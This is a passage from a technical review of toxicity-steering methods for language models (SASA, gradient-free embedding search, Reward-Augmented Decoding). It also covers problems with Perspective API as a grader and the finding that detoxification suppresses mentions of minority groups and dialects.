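The Safety-Aware Denoiser steers with examples of unsafe text instead of a trained classifier. Two methods for left-to-right generators also avoid training a separate model. SASA detects toxicity in vectors that the generator itself computes, and embedding search adjusts the numerical form of the prompt until the continuation gets a low toxicity score. Comparing them with Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) can test whether a separate small classifier is worth having.

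### A boundary in the generator's own vectors

PPLM already used a linear layer to classify text from the generator's output vectors, but it then had to backpropagate through the generator. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduce Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA), which uses such vectors to reweight the next-token probabilities directly.

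They ran two million comments from Jigsaw's later competition through the generator and kept its vector for the last token of each comment. A comment counted as non-toxic only if its toxicity label was exactly 0, which gave 1,401,758 non-toxic and 597,754 toxic comments. The toxic class therefore includes many borderline cases. From the vectors they computed the mean of each class, $\mu_{+}$ for non-toxic and $\mu_{-}$ for toxic, and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary within a class. The boundary follows from a formula, without any gradient training:

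$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}),\qquad c=\frac{\mu_{+}+\mu_{-}}{2}$$

The vector $w$ points from toxic towards non-toxic text, and the boundary is perpendicular to it and passes through the midpoint $c$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the influence of features that vary a lot in both classes. If two uncorrelated features differ equally between the class means but one has ten times the variance, that one gets a tenth of the weight. This method, called linear discriminant analysis, gives the best possible boundary if the classes are equally common and their vectors follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Ko and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at about 500,000 comments.

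To choose a token, the program appends each candidate $v$ to the prefix $x$, obtains the generator's new vector $h(x,v)$ and measures its signed distance from the boundary, called the margin:

$$m(v)=\frac{w^{\top}\big(h(x,v)-c\big)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A softmax turns the margins into shares $\pi(v)$ that add up to one, and the steering strength $\beta$ sets how much they count:

$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{m(v)}}{\sum_u e^{m(u)}},\qquad p_{\text{new}}(v)\propto p(v)\,e^{\beta\pi(v)}$$

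The table applies this to the prefix "My neighbour is a", with invented margins.

| Next word | Probability before | Margin | Share π | Steered, strength 5 | Steered, strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| bit | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

At strength 50, "teacher" also displaces the harmless "bit". In an equally extreme example from Ko and colleagues, the probability of "even", one of five candidates, rises from 4 to 99 per cent. They report no measure of variety, so it is unknown how much such narrow choices reduce the variety of the generated text.

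In SASA's published formula, the boundary's direction $w$ affects the steering, but its position does not. Moving the boundary changes every margin by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Like RAD, SASA therefore keeps steering even if all candidates are harmless. MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025) instead explains SASA as encouraging words on the non-toxic side of the boundary and penalising those on the toxic side.

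The formula has the same form as RAD's, with $\pi$ in place of the reward model's score. Ko and colleagues prove that it achieves the same kind of optimal balance as Mudgal and colleagues' rule, with high shares in place of high prefix values. The proof covers one token at a time and doesn't show that the direction $w$ is right.

Using the generator's own vectors could help classify unfinished sentences, because the vectors contain information about what that generator would write next. But SASA learns its boundary from complete comments, not prefixes.

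### SASA against Reward-Augmented Decoding

Ko and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), and Llama-3.1-Instruct (8 billion). They followed the standard test, graded toxicity with Perspective API, and ran both methods at strengths from 10 to 500. At equal strength, SASA's output was usually less toxic, but the two strengths multiply different scores, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar perplexity. "Challenging" prompts are those in RealToxicityPrompts that consistently led older models to generate toxic text.

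| Generator and prompts | Unsteered toxicity | RAD toxicity (perplexity) | SASA toxicity (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.327 | 0.114 (10.1) | 0.191 (10.2) |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.883 | 0.383 (10.3) | 0.545 (11.5) |
| Llama-2, non-toxic | 0.323 | 0.143 (6.4) | 0.188 (7.0) |
| Llama-2, challenging, medium steering | 0.870 | 0.550 (6.9) | 0.624 (6.8) |
| Llama-2, challenging, strongest steering | 0.870 | 0.481 (7.3) | 0.426 (7.2) |
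| Llama-3.1-Instruct, challenging | 0.727 | 0.408 (7.4) | 0.283 (7.4) |

The toxicity figures are average maximum toxicity. RAD is clearly better on GPT-2 Large, the two are close on Llama-2, and SASA is clearly better on Llama-3.1-Instruct. Ko and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model's vectors separate toxic from harmless text more sharply. RAD is also at a disadvantage on the Llama models because their tokens differ from those of its GPT-2 reward model, so the pattern doesn't prove internal vectors are the better source.

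SASA also did well with Llama-2 on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. It reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.468 to 0.142, with a perplexity of 6.3. RAD reached 0.264, with a perplexity of 10.5.

On the challenging prompts, SASA removed some kinds of toxicity far more thoroughly than others. At the highest strength, Llama-2's score for attacks on identity groups fell from 0.249 to 0.017, but its profanity score fell only from 0.929 to 0.380. Many of these prompts lead up to a swear word. One failure that Ko and colleagues list is a complaint about automated phone lines, where the swear word insults nobody. Adding a ban on 403 words to SASA reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

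The measured running times favour SASA.

| Generator | Unsteered | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 hours, 3.1 GB | 5.5 hours, 4.3 GB | 2.9 hours, 3.8 GB |
| Llama-2 | 2.9 hours, 15.5 GB | 5.6 hours, 16.7 GB | 3.1 hours, 17.3 GB |

These runs left out the caching that reduces RAD's computation, as Ko and colleagues acknowledge. SASA has no second model, but it has to run the generator on every candidate, and MIT puts the number of candidates at roughly ten. Judging by parameter count, this requires about 70 billion multiplications per token on Llama-2. RAD would need about 8 billion (7 billion for one run of the generator and 1.2 billion for ten runs of its small reward model). SASA may still be fast because a graphics processor can handle ten one-token extensions in a single batch, but this advantage could disappear on a busy server that already fills its batches with other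 users' requests.

### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

Embedding search leaves the next-token probabilities alone and changes the generator's input. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the token embeddings of each prompt separately. Their method is called TIDE. Let $X$ be the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the text that the generator writes from them. The scorer can be a closed service such as Perspective API, which returns a number and no gradient, so the program estimates the gradient by trial:

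1. It generates a continuation from $X$ and has it scored.
2. It makes $N$ copies of $X$ and adds different random noise, $\mu U_i$, to each.
3. It generates and scores a continuation from each copy.
4. It multiplies each noise pattern by the resulting change in the score and averages the results:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

5. It moves $X$ a fixed distance in the direction opposite to $g$. If this takes $X$ too far from the original embeddings, measured by the angle between them, the program pulls it back.
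6. It stops if the new continuation scores below 0.5, and otherwise repeats the process, up to ten times.

In a small example, a prompt consists of two numbers and has a score of 0.70, with $\mu=0.1$. Raising the first number by 0.1 lowers the score to 0.60, and raising the second by 0.1 increases it to 0.75. The two terms are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, and their average is $g=(-0.5,0.25)$, so the program raises the first number and lowers the second.

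Real prompts are much larger. A twelve-token prompt in GPT-2 Large has 15,360 numbers, and Saglam and Kalogerias used only eight noise patterns for this model. Even for a smooth function, such an estimate would be almost at a right angle to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of $\sqrt{8/15360}\approx0.02$ (a perfect match would be 1). The method is therefore closer to a random search that favours changes that helped. Saglam and Kalogerias found that using up to 128 patterns didn't reliably improve the results, and they suggest that a rough direction is enough. The supporting theory also assumes that $\Phi$ changes smoothly with $X$, which they say they can't verify. This assumption is doubtful when decoding is nearly deterministic, because a tiny change in $X$ can swap one word for another and make the score jump.

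The changes are not visible in the prompt's text. When the team converted the adjusted embeddings back to the nearest tokens, they always recovered the original prompt.

### Results and cost of embedding search

The main tests used 1,199 challenging prompts and three continuations per prompt. The temperature was 0.1, which makes the generator pick its most likely word almost every time. The first four score columns come from Perspective API, which also guided the search, and the last two come from Detoxify, which did not. The RAD scores are for the tested strength whose perplexity was closest to that of embedding search.

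| Generator | Unsteered | SASA, strength 100 | RAD | Embedding search | RAD, by Detoxify | Embedding search, by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 | 0.576 | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 | 0.331 | 0.275 | 0.144 | 0.237 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.579 | 0.209 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.114 |

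Embedding search reduces toxicity on all four generators. With Detoxify as the grader, it still clearly outperforms RAD on Qwen and Gemma but performs almost the same on the other two. On GPT-2 Large, its advantage shrinks from 25 to 6 per cent. Its toxicity probability as measured by Perspective is close to zero on three generators, largely because the stopping rule uses the same scorer and the same threshold of 0.5.

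Each step takes $N+1$ generations, which is nine for the three smaller models and 17 for Llama. The search averaged 1.6 to 3.2 steps on these prompts, so it took about 29 generations for GPT-2 Large and 54 for Llama. The published algorithm takes at least one step even if the original continuation is harmless. On BOLD, a set of mostly innocuous prompts for measuring bias, checking the original continuation first would have avoided nearly all the work.

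Running the copies in a batch keeps the time manageable. The search averaged 9.0 seconds per prompt on Llama, with a median of 3.3, compared with 1.0 second for RAD. At a temperature of 1, where the generator's output varies much more, the team averaged eight continuations for every score. This raised the number of generations to 72 per step, and to about 160 per search for GPT-2 Large and 97 for Qwen. No continuation scored above 0.5 in this setting.

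With this many drafts, a plain filter is a strong baseline. Unsteered Qwen at temperature 1 wrote nothing toxic in 25 tries for more than a third of the same prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias don't report testing what happens if you pick the least toxic of an equal number of ordinary drafts, or of drafts from randomly altered prompts, so it is unclear how much the estimated gradient contributes.

The title's claim that no training is needed applies only to the steering procedure. The scorer is a trained classifier, and the search uses it on every draft. The researchers thank the Perspective team for raising their usage quota. Anyone who used a local scorer such as Detoxify instead would again be running a separate classifier.

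### Why SASA failed in the retest

SASA barely changed toxicity in the retest, even though Saglam and Kalogerias used its developers' code. They attribute this to the low temperature, which concentrates nearly all the probability on one word. That can't be the whole explanation, because RAD worked well at the same temperature.

The softmax in SASA's formula may account for the difference. At a temperature of 0.1, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes $10^{10}$ times as likely. If twenty candidates have similar margins, each gets a share of about 0.05, so at strength 100 steering lowers a candidate with a share of zero by a factor of only $e^{5}$, or about 150, relative to the others. RAD scores candidates independently, and a difference of 0.5 between two scores gives a factor of $e^{50}$, which is enough to reverse the order. This explanation assumes that the program adds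 the steering term after applying the temperature.

At a temperature of 1, SASA with a strength of 100 reduced GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448. On Qwen, SASA reduced it only from 0.589 to 0.558, compared with 0.481 for RAD. Developers of a competing method ran the retest, but it still suggests that a boundary may work well in one generator and hardly at all in another.

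### Internal and external classifiers compared

Experiments on detecting harmful text, without steering, show more directly how much information a generator's vectors contain. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained several classifiers on the vectors of a frozen Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to chatbots, simply pooling the vectors and applying a linear layer gave an F1 score of 73.5 per cent. A separate classifier with 780 million parameters scored 82.2, and an internal classifier with 35 million parameters, which learned which tokens and layers to use, scored 84.5. The vectors evidently contain the information needed to detect harmful text, but a simple linear classifier misses some of it, and SASA uses only one vector per text.

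In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) fed a single vector, the last token's in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, into a six-layer classifier with 12.6 million parameters. Its F1 on the safety dataset AEGIS 2.0 was 83.5 per cent, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard, a separate model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison favours the internal classifier, which they had trained on AEGIS 2.0, and they took the other models' scores from other papers. They conclude that the classes are linearly separable, but results from a six-layer network can't show that.

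Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear classifiers on a model's vectors detected jailbreaks as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size. At that ratio, a separate classifier would need about 160 million parameters to match linear classifiers on the vectors of an 8-billion-parameter generator. RAD's reward model has slightly fewer.

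The methods also differ in what they require from the user.

| | SASA | Embedding search | Separate classifier (RAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the generator | Internal vectors and logits | Input embeddings and finished text | Logits |
| Labelled data | 500,000 to 2 million comments | None beyond the scorer's own training | 2 million comments |
| Moving to a new generator | Recompute all vectors and the boundary | Retune the search settings | Reuse, preferably with the same tokens |
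| Main delay | One generator run per candidate | Many complete drafts per prompt | One small-model run per candidate |
| Source of the score | The generator's own vectors | Any toxicity scorer | The reward model |

Saglam and Kalogerias describe their embedding search as suitable for black-box models, but users cannot change the embeddings through a service that accepts only text. In practice, SASA and embedding search both need a generator that the user can run, whereas DExperts could steer GPT-3 through an API that returned only some of the token probabilities.

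The strongest reason to keep a separate model is that people can examine it without the generator. They can test it on labelled comments, find the insults it misses, retrain it and use the new version with several generators. SASA's boundary works only with the vectors it was learned from, so any retraining of the generator can make the boundary out of date. SASA also depends on the generator's abilities, as Ko and colleagues acknowledge. If the generator represents a veiled insult as friendly, SASA can't detect it.

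A separate model requires extra memory and computation. If it is as small as GPT-2 Small, it also probably uses context less well than the 8-billion-parameter generator it corrects, for example when interpreting a quotation or a sarcastic remark. Speed is a weaker objection, because *Predict, Don't React* (2026) found that separate guard models could keep up with an 8-billion-parameter generator, although they were checking its text and not scoring several candidates for each word.

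A system can also use both the generator's own vectors and a separately trained classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that internal and external classifiers pick up partly different signals, so combining them can work better than using either alone. That result concerns jailbreaks, but the combination might also help with toxicity, since an insult would have to get past both.

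## Perspective API: one classifier as training source, target and grader

Most toxicity figures for steering methods come from Perspective API, an online scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective has also supplied training labels for some steering classifiers, and embedding search and Quark directly optimize for a lower Perspective score. Its mistakes can therefore affect every stage, from the training data to the published result. Its scores have also changed over the years, making some comparisons between methods misleading.

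### How Perspective became the standard

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute its success partly to convenience. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

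RealToxicityPrompts adopted Perspective API in 2020, and HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many language models, followed in 2022. By then, anyone who wanted to compare a new method with older ones needed Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used the API: 61 to grade language models, 29 to filter training data, 50 to study online discussion and 83 as a baseline for other classifiers.

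They argue that nobody had properly validated Perspective as a training source, target or grader. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to raters required only one of the two. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic. Under the base-rate correction for classifiers trained on balanced data, a score of 0.5, the threshold in the standard test, would then mean only about a 3 per cent probability of toxicity in text of which 3 per cent is toxic.

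Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. This hardly matters for 20-token continuations, but Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested LTLA, their method of forecasting toxicity, on 1,000-token continuations. Unsteered GPT-2's average maximum toxicity on these was 0.369, slightly lower than on the short ones, even though a longer text gives the model more chances to produce something toxic. Unless the long texts were split before scoring, Perspective probably never scored most of their words.

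According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will run until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help in moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective measurement.

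### Scoring the same texts again

Evaluations that used Perspective API were already difficult to repeat, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. To measure the effect, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from 2020. When they did this in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent, although they report 49. The most toxic of the dataset's four bands shrank from 25,000 full sentences to 5,228.

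Many of the changes corrected obvious errors. The score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer version also rated 232 prompts as toxic that the older one had not, and those with the largest increases mostly contained misspelled or compound swear words. The newer version is probably the better grader, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

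How prompts are grouped also affects the results. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations of five older models, and measured toxicity fell. When they also rescored the prompts and sorted them again into toxic and non-toxic, measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts, even though the texts hadn't changed. This is probably because the milder prompts had left the toxic group and the harsher ones that remained led to more toxic continuations.

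The HELM team rescored the output of 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On its main measure, the share of toxic output, 24 models changed rank. The largest move was by OpenAI's text-curie-001, which rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Only 13 models had new values, and the other changes in rank happened because neighbouring models moved. The models' shares were also close together, with 17th place at 0.083 and 34th at 0.101 after rescoring, so differences in rank within that range meant little even before the grader changed.

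The researchers also rescored six sets of output from GPT-2, five of them from detoxification methods. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method only a few months old, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Most of the older methods kept their relative order, but UDDIA looked worse compared with them, and GPT-2 further trained on non-toxic text looked better.

### LTLA's comparison table

A paper that copies old scores and adds new ones is therefore comparing scores from two graders. The February 2026 version of LTLA's comparison table appears to do this. It gives unsteered GPT-2 Large an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 and PPLM 0.520, so PPLM appears to make the text much more toxic. The 2021 DExperts paper by Liu and colleagues shows where the figures come from.

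| Method | Toxicity, DExperts table | Toxicity, LTLA table | Perplexity, DExperts table | Perplexity, LTLA table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.385 | 25.45 | 25.57 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.520 | 32.58 | 32.58 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 32.41 |

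Every row matches to the last digit except GPT-2's, which is almost certainly a newer measurement. *TRACE Back from the Future* has the same figures for these five rows and cites the DExperts paper as the source for all but GPT-2's. Another experiment in TRACE gave GPT-2 a score of 0.386, and Deng and Raffel measured 0.384 in 2023. In 2021, PPLM scored slightly below GPT-2, so it had almost no effect but did no harm.

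Perplexity helps to separate a change in the grader from a change in the text. Both papers computed it with GPT-2 XL, a fixed model, and GPT-2 Large's perplexity barely changed. The generated text was evidently much the same in kind, so the fall in score from 0.527 to 0.385 must come mainly from Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the old output, PPLM and GPT-2 kept their relative standing. A current score for PPLM would therefore be close to 0.385.

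Further training also looks worse than no method in LTLA's table, at 0.428, although it reduced toxicity by about a fifth in 2021. On toxicity probability the distortion is greater still, with 0.254 for GPT-2 and 0.518 for PPLM. (LTLA's main table labels this column average toxicity, but the full table in its appendix labels the same numbers as probabilities.)

The mixture also exaggerates LTLA's advantage over DExperts. LTLA's average maximum toxicity of 0.152 is less than half of the 0.314 its table lists for DExperts. But Deng and Raffel's 2023 table gives DExperts 0.201 with the same perplexity of 32.41, which suggests that the lower score comes from rescoring the original texts. LTLA's average is only about a quarter lower than that. The toxicity probability for DExperts is also lower in the 2023 table, at 0.021 instead of 0.128, compared with 0.015 for LTLA.

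MuCoLa's results from 2022 require similar caution. The comparison has the same figures for GPT-2, further training and DExperts as Liu and colleagues reported, so only MuCoLa's own row seems to be new. If Perspective had already become more lenient by then, part of MuCoLa's advantage comes from being scored later.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts together, publishing the texts with the date of scoring, and treating scores for unpublished texts as not comparable. Liu and colleagues released their texts, so researchers who already have access to Perspective can correct LTLA's table before the service closes.

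### Classifier and grader from the same family

Even with fresh scores, the steering classifier and the grader have often learned from related data. Jigsaw built Perspective and also released the comments that most steering classifiers train on. Raters followed similar instructions when labeling those comments and Perspective's training data. If they tended to overlook a certain kind of insult, both models may have learned to miss it.

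Suppose a generator writes 1,000 toxic texts, and the steering classifier and the grader each miss 100 of them. Steering removes the 900 that the classifier catches. The more the grader's misses overlap with the classifier's, the fewer of the remaining 100 texts the grader detects.

| Texts that both models miss | Toxic texts left after steering | Toxic texts the grader finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unrelated errors) | 100 | 90 |
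| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 |

In the last row, the published result would be a 98 per cent reduction from the 900 toxic texts that the grader found at the start, but the true reduction is 90 per cent. Nobody has measured this overlap for the classifiers and generators in these experiments, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

Some methods are more closely linked to the grader. Liu and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on the 2 per cent of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic, then used Perspective to grade the model's output. TRACE fits its classifier to Perspective's scores for GPT-2's output. Hartmann and colleagues mistakenly include DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels. Humans labelled its training comments, so it shares only the Jigsaw background with Perspective.

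TRACE's list of word weights is too simple to reproduce most of Perspective's judgements, but it can reproduce a bias against a single word. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a grader scores texts as more toxic for containing the word "gay", a classifier fitted to its scores will lower that word's weight, and the steered generator will use the word less often. The grader's toxicity scores will then fall, even if the generator's only change is to mention gay people less.

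### Grading with the score that a method lowers

The distortion is greatest when a method lowers a score and the same score measures its success. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The effect can be calculated for the simple case in which a program writes many drafts and keeps those with low scores. As in the analysis of gradient methods, a draft's score is $s=t+e$, an ideal judge's score plus the classifier's error. A second grader returns $t+e'$. If the errors are unrelated to $t$ and everything follows a normal distribution, the grader will confirm this share of the fall in $s$:

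$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Cov}(e,e')}{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Here Var is the variance, which measures how much a quantity differs between drafts, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two errors rise and fall together. Suppose real differences account for 60 per cent of the variance in scores and errors for the other 40 per cent, both graders make errors of the same size, and selection lowers the score by 0.50.

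| Grader | Correlation of errors | Measured fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steering classifier itself | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A classifier from the same family | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| An independent grader | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An independent grader measures the average improvement correctly even though it makes as many mistakes as the first. A method that searches for low scores may inflate the result further, because it can find unusual texts where the classifier's errors are larger.

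This may be why embedding search, which was guided by Perspective, lost most of its lead over Reward-Augmented Decoding on GPT-2 Large when Detoxify graded the outputs. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle competitions, so even this comparison isn't fully independent. Constrained Discrete Diffusion's violation rate of zero is the extreme case, since the classifier used to steer generation was almost certainly also used to measure violations.

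### Proposals for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools instead of relying on a company's. Five of their ten requirements are technical: fixed and citable versions, a stated definition with limits, the use of context, scores that reflect how much people agree, and separate testing for each language. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, which shows the need for separate testing.

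The paper's governance requirements are independence from the systems under test, openness to outside audit, a definition developed with the communities that abuse affects, regular published audits, and funding that doesn't depend on one institution. Its precedent is Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. The paper also calls for three scholarly associations to set up a permanent working group and for Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

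Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. This archive is a fixed reference for those texts, but it has no scores for the new texts that a new steering method produces. Researchers could train a copy of Perspective on the archive, though the copy would also learn Perspective's errors. The proposals are untested and don't include an estimate of what a successor would cost.

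### Substitutes and their agreement with people

Researchers can keep a copy of an open classifier such as Detoxify, so it can't change without their knowledge. Shared errors remain a problem, and according to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. The open guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written definition of harm. Their results depend on its wording, so a paper has to publish both the definition and the model version. OpenAI's free moderation service would leave researchers dependent on a provider, as they are with Perspective, because OpenAI can replace the model behind it.

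Hartmann and colleagues assess these tools by their design and report no test of how well they agree with people. Two open classifiers, MuCoLa's RoBERTa model and DATG's encoder, each matched about 93 per cent of human labels on held-out Jigsaw comments, but such agreement may not extend to other material. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was only 0.33. Incivility differs from toxicity, which explains some of the gap, but researchers often use Perspective as if they were the same.

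A general language model can also grade toxicity. The TRACE evaluation gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini all 25 continuations of a prompt at once to rate from 1 (toxic) to 5 (non-toxic).

| Generator | Toxicity probability, Perspective | Non-toxicity rating, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unsteered | 0.23 | 4.39 |
| Gemma-2B, retrained with DPO | 0.06 | 4.65 |
| Gemma-2B with TRACE | 0.02 | 4.69 |

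The two graders rank the methods in the same order. This supports the claim that TRACE reduces toxicity, since TRACE's classifier never learned from GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of TRACE are almost the same as its ratings of DPO, a method that retrains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The experiment also didn't compare GPT-4o-mini's ratings with people's, so it can't show which grader is closer to a human reader.

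Human raters are the standard for judging the other graders, but using them for everything is impractical. The usual test produces 250,000 continuations per method, which would require 750,000 judgements with three raters each. The DExperts evaluation collected 2,880 judgements in all, and the raters put DExperts ahead of all four competitors, as Perspective had. Pozzobon and colleagues also warn that reading large amounts of abuse can cause lasting psychological harm.

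Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated open classifier reported alongside them. One way to combine the two is to let the classifier sort all the texts and have people read a random sample from each group. If $f$ is the share of texts that the classifier flags, $q_1$ the toxic share that readers find among flagged texts and $q_0$ the toxic share among the rest, then

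$$\text{true rate}\approx f\,q_1+(1-f)\,q_0$$

Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 10,000 texts. Readers find 120 toxic texts in a sample of 200 flagged ones, and 4 in a sample of 400 unflagged ones. The estimated share of toxic texts is $0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.01=0.0395$, or about 4 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. This takes 600 readings instead of 10,000 and corrects for both false alarms and missed toxic texts. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged texts, so additional readings should go there.

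## The 2021 audits and a 2026 study of individual readers

Toxicity classifiers are trained on online comments, mostly in English, that people have labelled. The labellers can misread a dialect they don't speak, or take offence where another reader would not, and steering applies their judgements to everyone. Two teams measured the effects in 2021, using generators that are old and small by today's standards. In 2026, another team tried to fit the steering to each reader.

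### Human ratings after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to reduce toxicity in a generator with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained new versions on web documents with low Perspective scores, keeping only 22 per cent of the documents at the strictest limit. They steered the original with PPLM. They also filtered its output, drawing up to four drafts and returning the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the least toxic draft if none scored that low. The table shows toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective API.

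| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictly filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter, up to four drafts | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three combined | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The filter did much better than PPLM, but the PPLM and MuCoLa papers don't include this comparison. The filter also used a stronger classifier, a fine-tuned encoder rather than PPLM's single linear layer, so the gap doesn't come only from the choice between filtering and steering.

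Human raters then judged 300 continuations per method, with at least three raters for each text. The team oversampled texts with high Perspective scores and used weights to correct for this. Average human ratings and Perspective scores fell roughly together, so the methods did remove toxicity that people recognise. But the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.49.

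High Perspective scores became less reliable as toxicity fell. After strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The falling base rate of toxic text would be enough to produce this pattern. The most extreme result, from combining all three methods, is based on only three texts in that range.

Perspective gave high toxicity scores to some obviously harmless text. It gave 0.90 to a description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons that mentions spiccato, a bowing technique. Five of the seven examples that Welbl and colleagues print contain a word that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur, which probably explains their high scores.

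Other false alarms involve minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the unmodified generator's outputs that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7 per cent of all its outputs. For the generator trained on the most strictly filtered documents, it appeared in 30.2 per cent of high-scoring outputs. One member of the team read 50 such texts and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

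### How a correlation turns into avoidance

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why classifiers link minority groups with toxicity. Abusive comments often target these groups, so the groups' names are common in toxic training examples. Raters who don't know African American English (AAE) also tend to label harmless text in that dialect as toxic.

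To see what steering does with such a link, suppose that 10 per cent of all training comments are toxic, but 30 per cent of those containing the word "gay" are. A classifier that relies too heavily on single words might give "My neighbour is gay" a non-toxicity score of 0.7 and "My neighbour is tall" a score of 0.9, although both sentences are harmless. The steering rule then changes the odds of "gay" against "tall" as follows.

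| Method | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| FUDGE, strength 1 | 0.78 |
| FUDGE, strength 9 | 0.10 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, strength 10 | 0.14 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, strength 100 | 0.000000002 |

At the highest strength, the generator almost never describes a neighbour as gay. This avoidance and a real fall in abuse look the same in toxicity scores, so part of SASA's large reduction in attacks on identity groups could have come from the model mentioning those groups less often.

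Steering can suppress a dialect more than a single word because a dialect affects spelling and grammar throughout a sentence. Suppose each token of a sentence is 1.2 times as likely in toxic comments as in harmless ones. Over 20 tokens, DExperts at strength 2 divides the sentence's weight by $1.2^{40}$, or about 1,500, before the rescaling at each step.

### Text about and by minority groups

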